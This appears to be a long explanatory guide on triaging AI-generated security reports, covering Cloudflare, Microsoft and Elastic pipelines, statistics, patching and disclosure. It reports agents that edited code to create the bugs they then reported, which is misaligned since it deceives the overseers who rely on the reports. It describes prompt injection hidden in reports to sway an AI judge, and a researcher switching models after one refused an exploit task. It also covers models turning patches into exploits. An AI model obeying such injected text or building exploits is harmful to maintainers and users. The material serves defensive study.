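Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes such a system at an internet infrastructure company. Before an agent can file a finding, it must state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. This removes empty claims, such as a report that someone with write access to a database can write to it. Ordinary code checks that the cited files exist. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. The proof of concept must run on the original source code, because agents sometimes edited the code to make their exploit work and then reported the bug they had created.

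Surviving findings go to a second system that runs on a different model. It removes duplicates, then uses Cloudflare's configuration files, wiki and tickets to judge whether an attacker could reach each flaw in the software as the company runs it. Checking every pair among 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons, so ordinary code first picks out findings that share files, functions or rare words, and the model compares only those.

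| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| After the first validation | about 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another scanning system | 13,841 |
| After removing duplicates | 8,399 |
| After removing low-risk findings and those filed against the wrong component | 7,245 |

These totals show how much the system removed, but not how often the removals were correct. Cloudflare gives no rate of missed flaws, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code. The share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes this to better background information for the agents that search for flaws, but a more lenient validator would have produced the same fall.

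### MDASH and the GitHub pilot

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, has more than 100 specialised agents. Some of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix flaws on their own. One task was to judge reports from static-analysis tools, which search source code for flaws without running it. Microsoft has published an interview with Team Atlanta's Taesoo Kim about how the contest shaped MDASH.

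In MDASH, agents called debaters argue for and against each finding. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, a finding becomes more credible if a debater can't refute it. A failed refutation is stronger evidence the more often debaters refute false findings.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reports that the system failed on 52 of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark. It did not find the flaw in 8 cases, found it but rejected it as a false positive in 10, and could not produce a working proof of concept in 34.

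The judge wrongly rejected 10 of about 1,500 real flaws, an error rate below 1%, but the test was favourable. The benchmark supplies a description of each flaw, which a real scan would not have. It also contains only real flaws, so a judge that accepted everything would have made no errors. In another test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a driver and reported nothing false. That test checked for both missed flaws and false reports, but it was a single run on one small program.

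The 34 failed proofs also matter for Cloudflare's system, because Cloudflare treats any finding without a working proof of concept as fake. That rule keeps bad reports away from engineers, but it also discards some real flaws that are hard to trigger.

In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub tried MDASH on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which went privately to the maintainers.

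In Microsoft's pilot with GitHub, a Microsoft model did the scanning and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. The pilot therefore supports using models together with specialists, but provides little evidence about models alone.

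By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. They may not yet have reached the other 44 flaws, so they considered at least 56% worth fixing. One ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin, and that the checked reports made this much faster. A Netty maintainer said the hard part was now fixing the flaws, which depends on how much time maintainers have.

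### Elastic's eight stages

Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, pays outsiders for vulnerability reports. It received more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system built on Claude that assesses one for about $2, in eight stages:

1. Summarise what the reporter claims.
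2. Decide whether the behaviour is a security problem or an intended feature.
3. Ask who could realistically attack, and whether they would gain anything they don't already have.
4. Check that Elastic still supports the product and version.
5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether an automated test could reproduce the flaw.
7. Recommend reproducing the report, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking for more information.
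8. Look for mistakes in the previous stages.

The second stage depends on rules that a general-purpose model would not know. For example, several Elastic products fetch web addresses by design, so a report of this behavior describes a vulnerability only if someone can bypass a restriction.

After the first analysis, a reviewing model does a separate adversarial review. It reads the original report and forms its own view before it sees the first analysis. In Elastic's tests, this review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases. If the two analyses fundamentally disagree, the system stops and holds the report for an engineer. An engineer makes the final decision on every report.

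In Elastic's test on 764 old reports, the system agreed with the engineers' decisions on 85% of them. Repeating an engineer's mistake counted as agreement. Elastic tuned the system's rules on its whole history of more than 3,300 reports, which probably includes the 764, so agreement on new reports may be lower. The company says performance on new reports is what matters.

### What 85% agreement can hide

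Suppose the engineers had accepted 76 of the 764 reports, or about 10%, as valid. A system that rejected every report would agree with the engineers on the other 688, or 90%. It would score higher than Elastic's system even though it would miss every valid report.

A system with 85% agreement disagrees with the engineers on about 115 of the 764 reports. The agreement rate would be the same whether the system accepted 115 invalid reports and missed no valid ones, or missed all 76 valid reports and accepted 39 invalid ones.

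Base rates this low occur in practice. Help Net Security's *91% noise* covers a Ghost Security study in which only 180 of 2,116 alerts from conventional code scanners were real. A reviewer that rejected every alert would have been right 91% of the time.

The figure that matters most to users is the share of valid reports that the system rejects. Elastic gives no breakdown of the 764 by outcome, but some of its other figures allow a rough estimate. On a sample of 300 reports, the system reached 84% agreement, and 68% of the reports it accepted were valid. Elastic also says that the system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If that was true of the sample as well, the numbers work out as follows:

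- The system accepted 90 reports, of which 61 were valid and 29 were not.
- It disagreed with the engineers on 48 reports, which is 16% of 300. Since 29 of these were invalid reports that it accepted, the other 19 were valid reports that it rejected.
- The sample therefore contained 80 valid reports, and the system missed 19 of them, or 24%.

More generally, if the system accepts a share *f* of the reports, the share of valid reports it misses is

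(0.16 − 0.32*f*) / (0.16 + 0.36*f*).

The result depends heavily on *f*, and Elastic chose the sample to cover different kinds of report, so 30% may be the wrong value.

| Share accepted (assumed) | Valid reports in the sample | Valid reports missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| 30% | 80 | 19 | 24% |
| 40% | 91 | 10 | 11% |

With 80 valid reports, rejecting every report would have scored 73%, so 84% is a real improvement. That score would still mean the system recommended rejecting about one in four valid reports.

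Elastic argues that such errors waste time but do not reduce safety, because a person reviews every report. This is true only if engineers examine the reports marked for rejection as carefully as the rest. The system is supposed to let them decide in minutes, and a well-written case for rejection could persuade a busy engineer. Elastic could test this by giving engineers some of the rejected reports without the system's analysis and seeing whether they reach the same decision.

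### A judge swayed by the report's wording

In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's language without checking it. If a reporter called a flaw critical, the model tended to start from that rating. Elastic says its engineers have the same bias.

Elastic has the second model score the report before it sees the first model's score. This stops the second model from copying the first, but both still read the reporter's own description. A stricter remedy would reduce each report to its bare claim (the version, the function, the input and the expected effect) and give the judge only that and the code. A reviewer can also test whether wording affects the judge's verdict by submitting the same report twice, once describing the flaw as critical and once as minor.

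A reviewing model can also reject a real finding because it is worded vaguely. In one of the ten cases that MDASH wrongly rejected, the scanning model had correctly found a use-after-free, but described it as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The validating model could not find code that did so and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the scan with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the line that led to the memory being freed, which gave the validator something specific to check. Sending vague findings back for more detail before rejecting them would help.

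Vague findings are common. According to CyberScoop, AI tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there, which leads to reports full of speculation. The article quotes Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, who calls this "a reasonable bias for an exploratory tool".

A model told to refute findings could have the opposite bias and invent reasons to reject them. Elastic's system, for example, at first rejected valid reports of cross-site scripting. Whoever sets up a judge should therefore test it on real flaws as well as on safe code that looks dangerous. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a benchmark for this purpose, with 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages.

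### Errors that models share

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 200 of 1,000 false reports. If their errors are independent, both accept only about 40 of the same reports, so requiring both to agree removes most of the false reports that one judge would accept. If instead 100 of each judge's errors come from a shared misconception and the rest are independent, both accept about 111. Adding more judges with the same misconception cannot bring that number below 100.

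The false report about Wasmtime could cause this kind of error, because any model that had learned the old Rust rules might accept it.

Cloudflare's remedy is to use different models for finding flaws and for judging them. This probably helps, although models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share some misconceptions. Microsoft also says that MDASH includes a separate model as an independent check, but The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* notes that the company did not say which models it used. In a later experiment on the 52 failures, all the scanning and validating models came from OpenAI. The system solved 19 of the 52, so related models can still be useful together. Since all 52 flaws were real, the experiment did not test whether the models would accept the same false reports.

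A reviewer can measure how often two judges make the same mistakes by testing them on old reports with known outcomes. If each judge accepts 20% of the false reports and their errors are independent, both should accept the same false report 4% of the time. A much higher figure means they share errors and the second judge needs a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code. Such evidence does not remove every error. Dong and colleagues combined a verification agent with automatically generated proofs of concept, and 7 of the 31 candidates their system reported in a benchmark were still false.

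Requiring two judges to agree also loses more real findings. If each judge independently rejects 10% of valid reports, together they reject 19%. Elastic reduces this loss by sending serious disagreements to an engineer.

### Instructions hidden in a report

A reporter can include instructions to the judge in the report, such as to rate the flaw critical and recommend a payment. A language model receives these instructions and the evidence as one text, and may obey them. This is called *prompt injection*, and Elastic considers it the most likely attack on its system because anyone who can submit a report can try it.

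The main remedy is to limit what the model can do. Elastic's agent cannot contact the reporter or open a ticket with the developers. It saves its analysis to storage, and separate software posts the analysis as an internal comment for an engineer. The agent also cannot access the token that gives access to the company's HackerOne account. If the system tries to reproduce a flaw, it runs the reporter's steps on another temporary machine, in a container with no internet access.

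These limits contain the damage, but an engineer might still read and believe a manipulated verdict. Elastic counts the adversarial review as a further defence. On its own, this defence is weak because the second model reads the same report and might follow the same instructions. An oracle made of ordinary code avoids this problem because it tests the effect without reading the report.

Attackers cannot currently shift the system's standards gradually by sending many misleading reports, because the outcomes of reports do not change the rules. Elastic plans to let the system learn from engineers' decisions, which would remove that protection unless someone reviews each change to the rules.

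### When scanners disagree

Contrast Security ran three AI scanning set-ups on the same code, and they agreed on only 5% of findings. One used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic instructions, to imitate what an analyst might build as a side project, and another used several agents. When the company ran a single scanner three times on the same code, the scanner reproduced only 17% of its findings.

Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, quotes Contrast Security's view that AI will not "triage its way out of this problem". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software that monitors applications while they run, and it uses the same figures to promote its *AppSec runtime telemetry benchmark report*. The figures may well be accurate, but low agreement between tools does not show that the findings are false.

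Suppose a program has 270 real flaws, and each of three scanners finds a random third of them and reports nothing false. Each scanner reports 90 flaws. All three find the same 10, because the chance that all of them find a given flaw is 1 in 27. Together, the scanners find 190 different flaws. All three therefore agree on 10 of 190 findings, or 5%, although every finding is correct. A reviewer who kept only the unanimous findings would discard 180 real flaws.

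The 17% figure could arise in the same way. If a scanner has an even chance of finding each flaw in each run, three runs together will find seven-eighths of the flaws on average, but only one-eighth will turn up in all three. The runs then agree on 14% of the findings, again with no false findings. Similarly, one run of Cloudflare's original scanning tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together.

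Real scanners also report false findings, which lower agreement, so a low agreement rate could mean that the scanners are inconsistent or that they are inaccurate. The rate also depends on how people match the findings. If one scanner describes the palette flaw as a missing check and another as an out-of-bounds read, a simple comparison counts the same flaw as two findings.

Agreement is more useful for deciding what to test first. A finding that several different scanners report is usually more likely to be real than one that only a single scanner reports, unless the scanners share the same error. But if only one scanner reports a flaw, the others may have missed it, so the reviewer needs another reason to dismiss it.

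## Judging severity and deciding whether to dismiss, hold or fix

Once a reviewer has reproduced a fault, somebody has to decide whether it matters. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a report as "a claim, not a verdict". A report may turn out to be a serious finding, a minor issue, a duplicate, a bug with no effect on security, or wrong. A working reproduction makes the report more likely to be real, but the guide still leaves the decision to the maintainer.

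### From a fault to a vulnerability

To find out whether an attacker can reach a fault, the reviewer starts at the faulty line and works back to the places where outside data enters the program. Suppose two functions in the image library use the palette lookup. The main decoder rejects any pixel value that exceeds the palette before calling the lookup, but the function that makes previews does not. A reviewer who looked only at the decoder would dismiss a real flaw. Searching for every caller takes a few minutes, and running a malicious picture through the preview function then shows whether an attacker can reach the fault.

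The documentation may assign the missing check to the caller, meaning the program that uses the library. If the manual requires callers to check pixel values before using the lookup, a program that skips this step contains the flaw, and the report belongs with that program's maintainers. This argument fails if the caller can't do the check. For example, if the library reads the palette from the file and doesn't expose its length, no caller can check pixel values against it. Even when callers can do the check, adding it once in the library may be easier than fixing every program that omits it.

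The reviewer also compares the attack with the threat model. An image library's threat model might say, "Picture files may come from attackers. We trust the program that calls the library and the person who chooses its settings." Under that model, a flaw that lets a malicious picture leak a server's memory is a vulnerability, while a crash that occurs only when somebody enters a nonsensical value in the settings file is at most a bug. But the threat model can be wrong about how people use the software. If a hosting company lets its customers edit those settings, one customer could crash a service that others share, so the maintainers may need to change the threat model instead of dismissing the report.

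If the fault passes these tests, its severity depends on what the attacker gains, what conditions the attack needs, and how many installations meet them. The reviewer should assess severity independently of the report's rating, since AI systems and maintainers often rate the same flaw differently.

### curl's 45 findings

The 45 findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanning service show how much these judgements change the result. curl had asked to take part, and Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported these problems otherwise.

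| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards: the proposed fix would have created the flaw | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's findings, 91% were genuine problems but only 11% were vulnerabilities, and the lower figure depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The project had raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard. If ten of them had, the vulnerability rate would have been 33% for the same findings. Anyone comparing such rates between projects, or between years at one project, needs to know the threshold used each time.

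The backwards finding is the most dangerous kind for a busy maintainer because it comes with a patch that looks like a small correction. Suppose the palette has 16 colours, numbered 0 to 15, and the parser correctly rejects any pixel value of 16 or more. An AI system reports that the check is too strict and proposes rejecting only values above 16. The patch would let the value 16 through, and the parser would then read just past the end of the palette. A maintainer can catch this by first testing the value 16 on the existing code and seeing that the parser rejects it, so there is nothing to fix.

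The 36 bugs still need work even though they are not vulnerabilities. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, 11 bugs remained unfixed.

### Explaining the threat model

Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes how a maintainer of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, explains the threat model to people who submit reports. The maintainer receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. Handling them would take 10 to 40 hours a week at the 30 to 60 minutes that Elastic allows for a typical report.

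The maintainer works through each report with an AI agent on a separate virtual machine and repeatedly challenges its conclusions, whatever they are. Usually this produces a long explanation of why the behaviour is not a vulnerability, which the maintainer sends back, often to another AI system. More rarely, the agent convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real. Some reporters keep escalating until they get their way, even when a quick look at the threat model would have answered them.

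Pushing back this hard saves time, but a model may drop a correct finding after repeated challenges. A reviewer who works this way could ask the agent to cite the sentence of the threat model that excludes the report. If it can't, it may have rejected the report only because the reviewer kept challenging it.

### Deciding how long to keep checking

No reviewer can investigate every report until all doubt is gone. A simple rule is to carry out the next check if

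*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the finding is real, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a report has an 8% chance of being real, and that a check takes four hours. The check pays if missing a real flaw would cost more than 4/0.08, or 50 hours.

| Chance that the finding is real | A four-hour check pays if a miss would cost more than |
|---|---|
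| 2% | 200 hours |
| 8% | 50 hours |
| 29% | 14 hours |
| 75% | 5 hours |

The last row resembles the situation at rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. According to Willison (2026), its maintainer received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About 75% of them contained something worth looking at. Some of those may be ordinary bugs, but closing reports unread would be hard to justify with a share this high.

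The rule holds only if the check detects every real flaw. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the condition becomes *spL* > *c*. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, researchers working only from the published reports reproduced 28% of real vulnerabilities. At that rate, a four-hour attempt on a report with a 29% chance of being real is worthwhile only if the loss from a miss would exceed about 49 hours, instead of 14.

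A second attempt may still be worthwhile after the first one fails. The failure lowers the chance that the report is real from 29% to about 23%. If the reviewer spends eight hours repairing the proof of concept, and this works for 70% of the remaining real flaws, as it did in that experiment, the attempt is worthwhile when missing a real flaw would mean losing more than about 50 hours. That makes the second attempt as worthwhile as the first, although it takes twice as long.

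Quick checks should come first because they reduce the number of slow ones. In the earlier example, 45 of 555 unintelligible reports were real, and existence checks ruled out 400 of the false ones. Trying to reproduce all 555 at four hours each would take 2,220 hours. Existence checks at five minutes per report would take 46 hours and leave 155 reports, which would take another 620 hours to try to reproduce. The total is 666 hours, and no real findings are lost.

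Estimating the loss is the hardest part. It includes an emergency release for the maintainers, but most of the harm falls on users. If a missed flaw would take an hour from each of 10,000 users, a four-hour check is worthwhile even when the chance that the report is real is only 0.04%. Maintainers of widely used software will therefore have far more worthwhile checks than they have time for. They can rank the checks by *spL*/*c*, the expected saving per hour of work, and start at the top.

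Reviewers should start their severity estimate from the worst thing the component could do where people actually use it. If they took the estimate from the report, anyone could get a finding handled sooner by predicting a catastrophe. A memory leak matters far more in a thumbnail server that handles files from strangers all day than in a tool that only the developers run on their own pictures.

Duplicate reports also affect the estimate. Node.js usually receives three to five a week, which suggests that if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real finding, another researcher may soon report it again. But attackers can use the same tools, so they are also more likely to find a flaw that several researchers have found.

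### What to record for each outcome

The reviewer ends by dismissing, holding or fixing the finding. A few sentences are enough to record the decision if they let someone else check it later.

| Decision | Example record for the image parser |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | The decoder rejects oversized pixel values before the lookup runs, and nothing else calls the lookup. Reopen if somebody adds another caller or removes the check. |
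| Hold | Bad read confirmed, but only with support for an old file format, which is off by default. Priya will decide by 15 January, or at once if somebody shows a leak. |
| Fix | New test: a 16-colour picture with a pixel value of 16. Version 2.4 reads past the palette and version 2.5 rejects the picture. Both accept the value 15. |

"AI slop" is a poor reason to dismiss a finding because nobody can check it or tell when it stops being true. The reason in the table depends on a particular check in the decoder. If a developer deletes that check two years later, a search of old records will show that it was the only thing preventing the fault. The project can also add a test that fails if the check disappears, so nobody has to remember to search.

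The reporter also needs to hear the decision. The PHP Foundation's guide warns that well-meaning reporters who get no answer become frustrated and eventually publish on their own.

A finding on hold needs an owner and a date, or it may stay on hold indefinitely. This happened with a PHP flaw that an outside security audit found in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), if a request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data only partly set up and later treat it as valid. This could corrupt memory, but nobody knew how an attacker could use it to run code.

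Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports why no fix followed. The possible repairs might have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to disable servers, or required code changes in many extensions. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to help, and the work stalled and restarted over many months.

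On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported the flaw together with a related one, and this time there was an exploit. Fixing the flaw became the PHP Foundation's top priority, and the project released the fix on 21 October. Holding the flaw in 2024 was not obviously wrong, given the evidence at the time. The mistake was to keep relying on "no known way to exploit this" for two years while AI systems became much better at finding exploits. A hold made for this reason should include a date for trying again with newer tools. The foundation says that a serious flaw with a stalled fix would now reach its leadership much sooner.

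Five days after the emergency release, PHP's developers put a third flaw on hold for a better reason. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw needs "a very unlikely combination" of settings, so the developers will fix it in a routine release. Anyone can check whether their own server has those settings, and the hold ends with the next release.

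Severity can also bring a release forward. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), curl published version 8.23.0 a few weeks early because of one report of a significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, which would not have changed the date on their own.

The most useful record of a fix is a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Gatti built a benchmark from 20 published vulnerabilities and planned to use the maintainers' own tests, but many of the fixes came with none. Gatti instead gave Claude Sonnet the advisory, the original code and the fix, had it write the missing tests, and ran each one on both versions. A maintainer could do the same, although a model that has seen the fix may write a test that fits it too closely.

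### AI-written patches

The same AI system that reports a flaw can usually propose a patch, which is tempting for a maintainer with hundreds of reports. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, describe a large test of such patches. They chose six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser, and had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, try to repair each one.

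The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability and combined each prompt with three set-ups of the working environment. Each model made 20 attempts per combination, or 540 per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. The researchers left out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
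| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to fall in the first group. A patch in the second group might stop the attack by making the image parser reject every picture that has a short palette, so users could no longer open harmless ones.

The share of clean fixes was 31% when prompts gave the models correct, carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% when prompts were wrong about the cause or the repair. A maintainer should therefore confirm the diagnosis before passing it to a patching tool, especially since maintainers in the study by Liu and colleagues rejected a third of the fixes proposed in valid reports.

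More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. One of the six flaws let an attacker's text reach a component that runs text as instructions. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text first. An attacker may find another way to write the same instructions, so the sound repair is to replace the component with a restricted one.

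An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude, so at the average success rate a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. Each clean fix comes with about three patches that are not clean, and those prices don't include the work of identifying the clean one.

These results probably understate how well AI can fix ordinary flaws. All six vulnerabilities required changes in several places, whereas the palette fault may need only one added line. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, one of the study's authors explains that the team also wanted severe flaws less than about two months old, because a model may have memorised the fix for an older one. That makes the test fairer but harder than many earlier ones. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its limits on cost and tools may have reduced the models' performance. CyberScoop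 points out that the study did not include newer models such as Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the ways the patches failed are still worth testing for.

Automatic tests miss many of these failures. *SoK* (2026), a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, examined patches that had passed every automatic check and came from two relatively simple agent set-ups. Manual reviewers found mistakes in 20 of 53 patches from one set-up and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches blocked only the route that had caused the crash. Others added a check to the code that called a faulty memory function but didn't repair the function. One group used the length stated in a network message when the program should have used a length it had verified.

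More accurate systems in that study tested each patch against several different attacks, ran the repaired program on random inputs, or used a model to look for weaknesses in the patch. In the palette example, a patch that rejects only the pixel value 200 would pass a single test with that value. A reviewer should also try 16, the first forbidden value, and 15, the last permitted one, then open a set of ordinary pictures to check that they look the same as before. The preview function needs the same tests as the decoder.

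### What delay costs

Careful testing takes time, during which somebody else may find the flaw. If the chance of that is 1% a day, it reaches about 7% over a week, so waiting that long for a release that is already due adds little risk. Over 90 days it reaches about 60%. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the real figure for a particular flaw, but evidence from 2026 suggests it can rise sharply once any information about the flaw gets out.

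Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described one such case in August. Developers had published a patch for a flaw that let visitors read files outside a website's public folder. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving attempts at this kind of attack. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the original report to 11 August, the public patch to 14 August and the next step to 20 August.

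The timing alone is weak evidence, because automated programs try this old trick on websites all the time. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. Madhavapeddy's agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", according to the account quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One model's refusal is therefore little protection if an attacker can use a different one.

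Anthropic measured how quickly a model can turn a patch into an attack. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model found a way to crash the unpatched version for 14 of them and built 8 exploits that could run an attacker's code. An exploit counted only if it retrieved a random secret from the unpatched version and failed on the patched one. The first exploit took just under an hour, while patches took a median of 19 days to get from Firefox's public source code to users in a release.

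The researchers then tested the model on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without giving it the source code. It produced crashes for 18 and exploits that gave full control of the machine for 8, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. These tests favoured the attacker in some ways, since the Firefox exploits ran against one component without the rest of the browser's defences, and a real attacker also has to find and reach victims. Even so, building the exploit used to take experts weeks, and that delay gave users much of their time to update.

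Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14. In most cases it only caused a crash, which doesn't contradict the rating. But it gained full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", so a reviewer who puts a flaw on hold because of such a rating should ask whether the raters assumed a human attacker.

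Publishing a patch can therefore end a hold, regardless of the date in the record. It is safer to prepare and test the release first, then publish the patch and the release together. The release shouldn't wait for paperwork such as a CVE identifier. rclone's maintainer used to get an identifier in two or three days, but it now takes three or four weeks, and the maintainer releases fixes with the identifier marked as pending.

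PHP's developers tried to coordinate their release in this way, but only partly succeeded. According to the foundation, rumours spread on social media two days before the release, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and the software supplier Chainguard released copies of the fix early. Chainguard did not answer a request for comment. Attackers may already have known about the flaws by then, since InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release.

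Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them privately mainly produces duplicates. The PHP case supports his first claim, because OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws as Calif. This doesn't mean that maintainers should discuss every such flaw in public. Discussing most of curl's 36 ordinary bugs openly would probably do no harm and would save other people from reporting them again, but discussing a flaw that gives strangers control of a server would reveal the method to attackers who had not yet found it.

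A maintainer facing a serious flaw without a trustworthy patch can also tell users how to avoid the faulty code for now. The owner of the thumbnail server could refuse pictures with palettes until a tested repair is ready. Sometimes no such narrow measure is available. On the day of the PHP release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

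## Checking a summary report against the evidence beneath it

People who rely on a summary report need a way to check it without repeating the whole analysis. They can look for the record that supports each claim and reword or remove any claim that has none.

### Auditing a report claim by claim

The reviewer first lists each claim separately, because one sentence often contains several. The invented summary of the image library scan, "60 vulnerabilities, 12 critical, all file formats covered", contains four claims: the scan produced 60 findings, each of them is a vulnerability, 12 are critical, and the scan left out no format. The reviewer then marks each claim as a finding, a count, an absence or a judgement, because each kind must be checked against a different record.

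| Kind of claim | Example | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The palette lookup reads out of bounds | The memory-error detector's output for a named picture and version |
| Count | 60 vulnerabilities | A list with one row per item, which anyone can recount |
| Absence | No flaws in the preview code | A log of which preview files the system opened and how it searched them |
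| Judgement | 12 are critical | The rating scale, and the name of the person or model that applied it |

The best record is one the analysis produced while it ran, such as a program's output. AI agents often also keep a work log, but an entry such as "read the whole file, no problems" is itself a claim. To check it, the reviewer needs a record of which files the agent opened and which lines it received from each.

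A claim that fails this check may need only rewording. If 20 of the 60 findings describe the same palette fault and no person has reviewed any of them, the reviewer changes "60 vulnerabilities" to "60 unreviewed findings, covering at most 41 different faults". If the log stops halfway through the file formats, the reviewer replaces "all file formats covered" with a list of the formats the scan reached.

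Tracing each sentence of a summary back to the log can't reveal what the summary leaves out. So the reviewer also picks records from the log and looks for them in the summary. The number of records to pick depends on the error rate the reviewer wants to rule out.

### What the report has to contain

A reader can audit a report only if it identifies the exact version analysed and the model, prompts and tools used, links each claim to its record, and lists what the analysis skipped. Without the prompts, for example, the reader can't tell whether "no flaws in the preview code" came from a search for every kind of flaw or for only one.

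Human auditors already report information that helps a reader judge how thorough a search could have been. Trail of Bits' *cURL Security Assessment* (2022) reports that the work ran from 12 September to 7 October, and that four consultants spent five and a half engineer-weeks on it and six other people added five days. It also has sections on the test targets and on coverage. For an AI analysis, the closest equivalents to these figures are the number, length and cost of the runs.

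### Who confirmed curl's five vulnerabilities

In spring 2026 Stenberg agreed to let someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scan curl and send him the results. The report, dated 6 May, lists five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", labelled F1 to F5. Stenberg published the full text under his account name as *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026), so anyone can compare its summary with the work log underneath.

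The report meets many of the requirements. It identifies the exact state of the source code, links each finding to the relevant lines, and records where the scan found nothing. It omits the prompts and transcripts of the AI agents that read the files, and it refers to test programs and a "full table" that are not in the published text. Readers can still check several of the main claims using only the document.

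| Claim | Kind | What the rest of the report shows | Wording the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178,000 lines in scope | Count | The scan read about 64,000 lines one by one and searched the library for patterns | About 64,000 lines read in full |
| Five confirmed findings | Count and judgement | F2 is an "addendum to F4", and one repair would cover both | Four candidates, one of them in two parts |
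| None of the five involves memory corruption | Judgement | F5 describes a program freeing the same memory twice | Four of the five involve no memory corruption |
| No new gaps in test coverage | Absence | The scan skipped the full test run, found one gap and then examined it | One gap found and examined, full run skipped |
| The outcome fits curl's history of heavy auditing | Judgement | A scan that missed many flaws would have had the same outcome | Strike, or label as opinion |

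A reviewer who traces labels too quickly can also match a finding to the wrong evidence. The test for F4 is in a folder called verify_f5, because the findings were renumbered during the work. Someone looking for evidence of F5 might find that folder and conclude that a test had reproduced F5, although the scan checked it only by reading and searching the code.

The same AI system that produced the findings also judged them "confirmed". Agents read files in parallel, and the main session then re-read the source code before recording each candidate. A finding had to meet five conditions: the dangerous value had to come from outside, no earlier check could rule it out, the data type had to allow it, the code had to be reachable in an ordinary build, and the consequence had to be specific.

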